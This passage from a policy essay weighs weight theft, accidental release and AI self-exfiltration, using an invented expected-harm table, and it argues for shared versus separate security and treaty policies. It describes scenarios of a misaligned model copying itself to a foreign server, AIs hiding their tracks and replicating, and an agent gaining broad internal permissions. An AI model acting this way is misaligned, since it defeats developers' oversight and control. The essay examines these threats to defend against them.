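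Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack in calling for a congressional investigation and legally binding standards. The attack is a strong reason to investigate, because the public depended on the companies for most of the facts. But it doesn't help decide how strict a standard against theft should be, because no thief was involved.

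People also cite evidence of distillation to argue for stronger security around model weights. The American accusations of distillation against Chinese companies support better checks on customers, but not more spending on weight security, which would not have prevented the alleged distillation.

### An invented example

A developer that counts theft, accidental release and self-exfiltration together as "exfiltration risk" can end up spending money on the wrong threat. The numbers below are invented, and harm is on an arbitrary scale. Expected harm is each threat's yearly chance multiplied by its harm.

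| Threat | Chance per year | Harm | Expected harm | Halving this threat cuts the summed chance of a loss by | Halving it cuts total expected harm by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 4% | 10 | 0.40 | 31% | 20% |
| Accidental release | 2% | 4 | 0.08 | 15% | 4% |
| Self-exfiltration | 0.5% | 100 | 0.50 | 4% | 26% |
| Total | 6.5% | | 0.98 | | |

A developer that wants fewer losses of any kind should work on theft. Halving the chance of theft lowers the summed chance of loss from 6.5 to 4.5 percent, while halving the chance of self-exfiltration lowers it only to 6.25 percent. Self-exfiltration comes first if the goal is less harm, because halving its chance removes 0.25 units of expected harm, compared with 0.20 for theft.

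The second ranking depends heavily on the harm assigned to self-exfiltration. If that harm were 80 instead of 100, its expected harm would be 0.40, the same as for theft. Below 80, theft comes first on both measures. Two people can therefore agree on every probability in the table and still want opposite policies, because they disagree about this harm. Someone who agrees with Leike that an escaped copy would probably settle into a small criminal niche might choose a number well under 80, while someone who thinks the copy could end human control of AI would choose one far above 100.

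### Cost, dependence and uncertainty

The example leaves out cost. Suppose that halving theft or self-exfiltration costs $100 million, but halving accidental release costs only $5 million, because it mostly requires an automatic check on uploads. Each dollar spent preventing accidental release would then remove more than three times as much expected harm as a dollar spent on self-exfiltration, so accidental release would be the first priority even though it is the smallest threat in the table.

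The example also treats the threats as independent, although work on one can change another. Suppose the developer halves the risk of theft by letting AI agents run its network defences, but this raises the chance of self-exfiltration from 0.5 to 0.7 percent. The increase adds 0.20 units of expected harm, which cancels the benefit. *AI 2027* describes a more direct link, in which intelligence agencies worry that an escaped AI might seek refuge with a foreign adversary, so that one incident would cause the harms of both self-exfiltration and theft.

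Some policies change how much harm a threat would do without changing how likely it is. In the same scenario, the Chinese company runs the stolen Agent-2 but still advances at half the American developer's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. Export controls on chips would reduce the harm from theft by China without making theft harder. They would do much less to limit the harm from a published model that one person can misuse on rented machines.

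The largest omission is uncertainty about the numbers. Suppose the developer thinks the yearly chance of self-exfiltration is equally likely to be 0.05 percent or 5 percent. The average, about 2.5 percent, gives an expected harm of about 2.5, more than six times that of theft. But almost all of this comes from the higher guess. If the lower guess is right, the expected harm from theft is eight times that from self-exfiltration.

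A developer in this position should value research that would narrow the range, such as testing whether its models can reach their weights on its real network. It should also prefer measures worth having at either end of the range. A precise ranking based on the average would hide how little anyone knows.

### The case for one policy

Much of the basic work is the same for all three threats: keeping fewer copies of the weights, restricting who and what can read them, and isolating the systems that hold them. Shared measures can also reduce expected harm more than specialised ones. If an egress limit cut theft by a quarter and self-exfiltration by half, it would remove 0.35 of the 0.98 units of expected harm in the example, which is more than halving either threat alone would remove. In her talk, Thiergart similarly called theft just one of several reasons to secure leading AI companies.

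A company can also extend its insider-threat programme to its models, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend for government agencies. Staff and AI agents both need narrow permissions, and the security team can use many of the same logs to monitor both.

Treating the threats together also makes sense early in an incident, when nobody knows the cause. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's models. Hugging Face had to close off access and replace stolen credentials whether the attacker was a person or a model, and waiting to find out which would only have helped the attacker.

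The political argument for merging the threats is that simple messages attract support. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" were right to keep its wording ambiguous, because this let people with very different fears sign it. The signatories wrote that society may need time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", but they did not have to agree on which risks, or on whether anyone should slow down now.

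Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about superintelligence, objects in comments that Mowshowitz quotes. He suspects readers will take "emerging risks" to mean the recent breakouts, while many signatories mean future AIs that hide their tracks, replicate and overpower humanity. He also thinks security measures would not work against an AI that is rapidly improving itself.

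Soares is right that the phrase covers very different problems, but Mowshowitz has the better argument about this letter. The signatories asked for research into ways of pacing AI, which would be useful under many views of the risk. The ambiguity would do more harm in a law or a budget, where somebody has to decide which systems to inspect and what to fund. Soares' doubt about security may prove correct for superintelligence, but it doesn't justify guarding today's weights poorly.

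### Where one policy stops working

A developer can use one policy for basic security. It can delete forgotten copies of its weights and close connections that nobody needs without first deciding which threat is worst. It should also add an upload check at this stage, because general security work can easily miss mistakes made through approved channels.

The last and most expensive steps differ between threats. Stopping the most capable states from stealing weights may require years of work, strict vetting and new buildings. In 2025 Thiergart said that developers were not on track to have even the option of SL5, RAND's top security level. Even with all those measures in place, a misaligned model could still have broad permissions within the company's own systems. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has no reason to leave its data centre, because the company trusts it there with more and more of the work.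 Perfect protection of the weights would not have solved that problem. Alignment research might, but it would not stop a spy from stealing the weights.

A government also needs to know the cause of a loss before it responds. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes detailed plans for several kinds of crisis, including weight theft, the discovery of unacceptable risks, and an adversary developing advanced AI. Separate plans matter because the right response to one event can make another worse.

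Suppose Heron copies itself to a rented server in a rival country. American officials see the weights arriving there, assume the country's spies stole them, and order a cyberattack in response. The attack antagonises the one government that could quickly have the server switched off. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-enabled attacks may be hard to trace, which raises the risk of escalation between great powers. Officials can ask the host country to preserve the server and cut its connections before accusing anyone of theft.

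Separating the threats helps most with international agreements. States spy on one another, and few would stop because of a treaty. But rival states share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and in not losing control of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the US cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of self-preservation. Amodei thinks China might accept limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons for the same reason.

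A treaty against "exfiltration" in general would make agreement on those shared dangers depend on countries ending espionage. Negotiators would do better to start with a ban on publishing the most dangerous weights and a duty to warn other countries when a model has copied itself abroad. Each country would still have to guard its weights against foreign spies.
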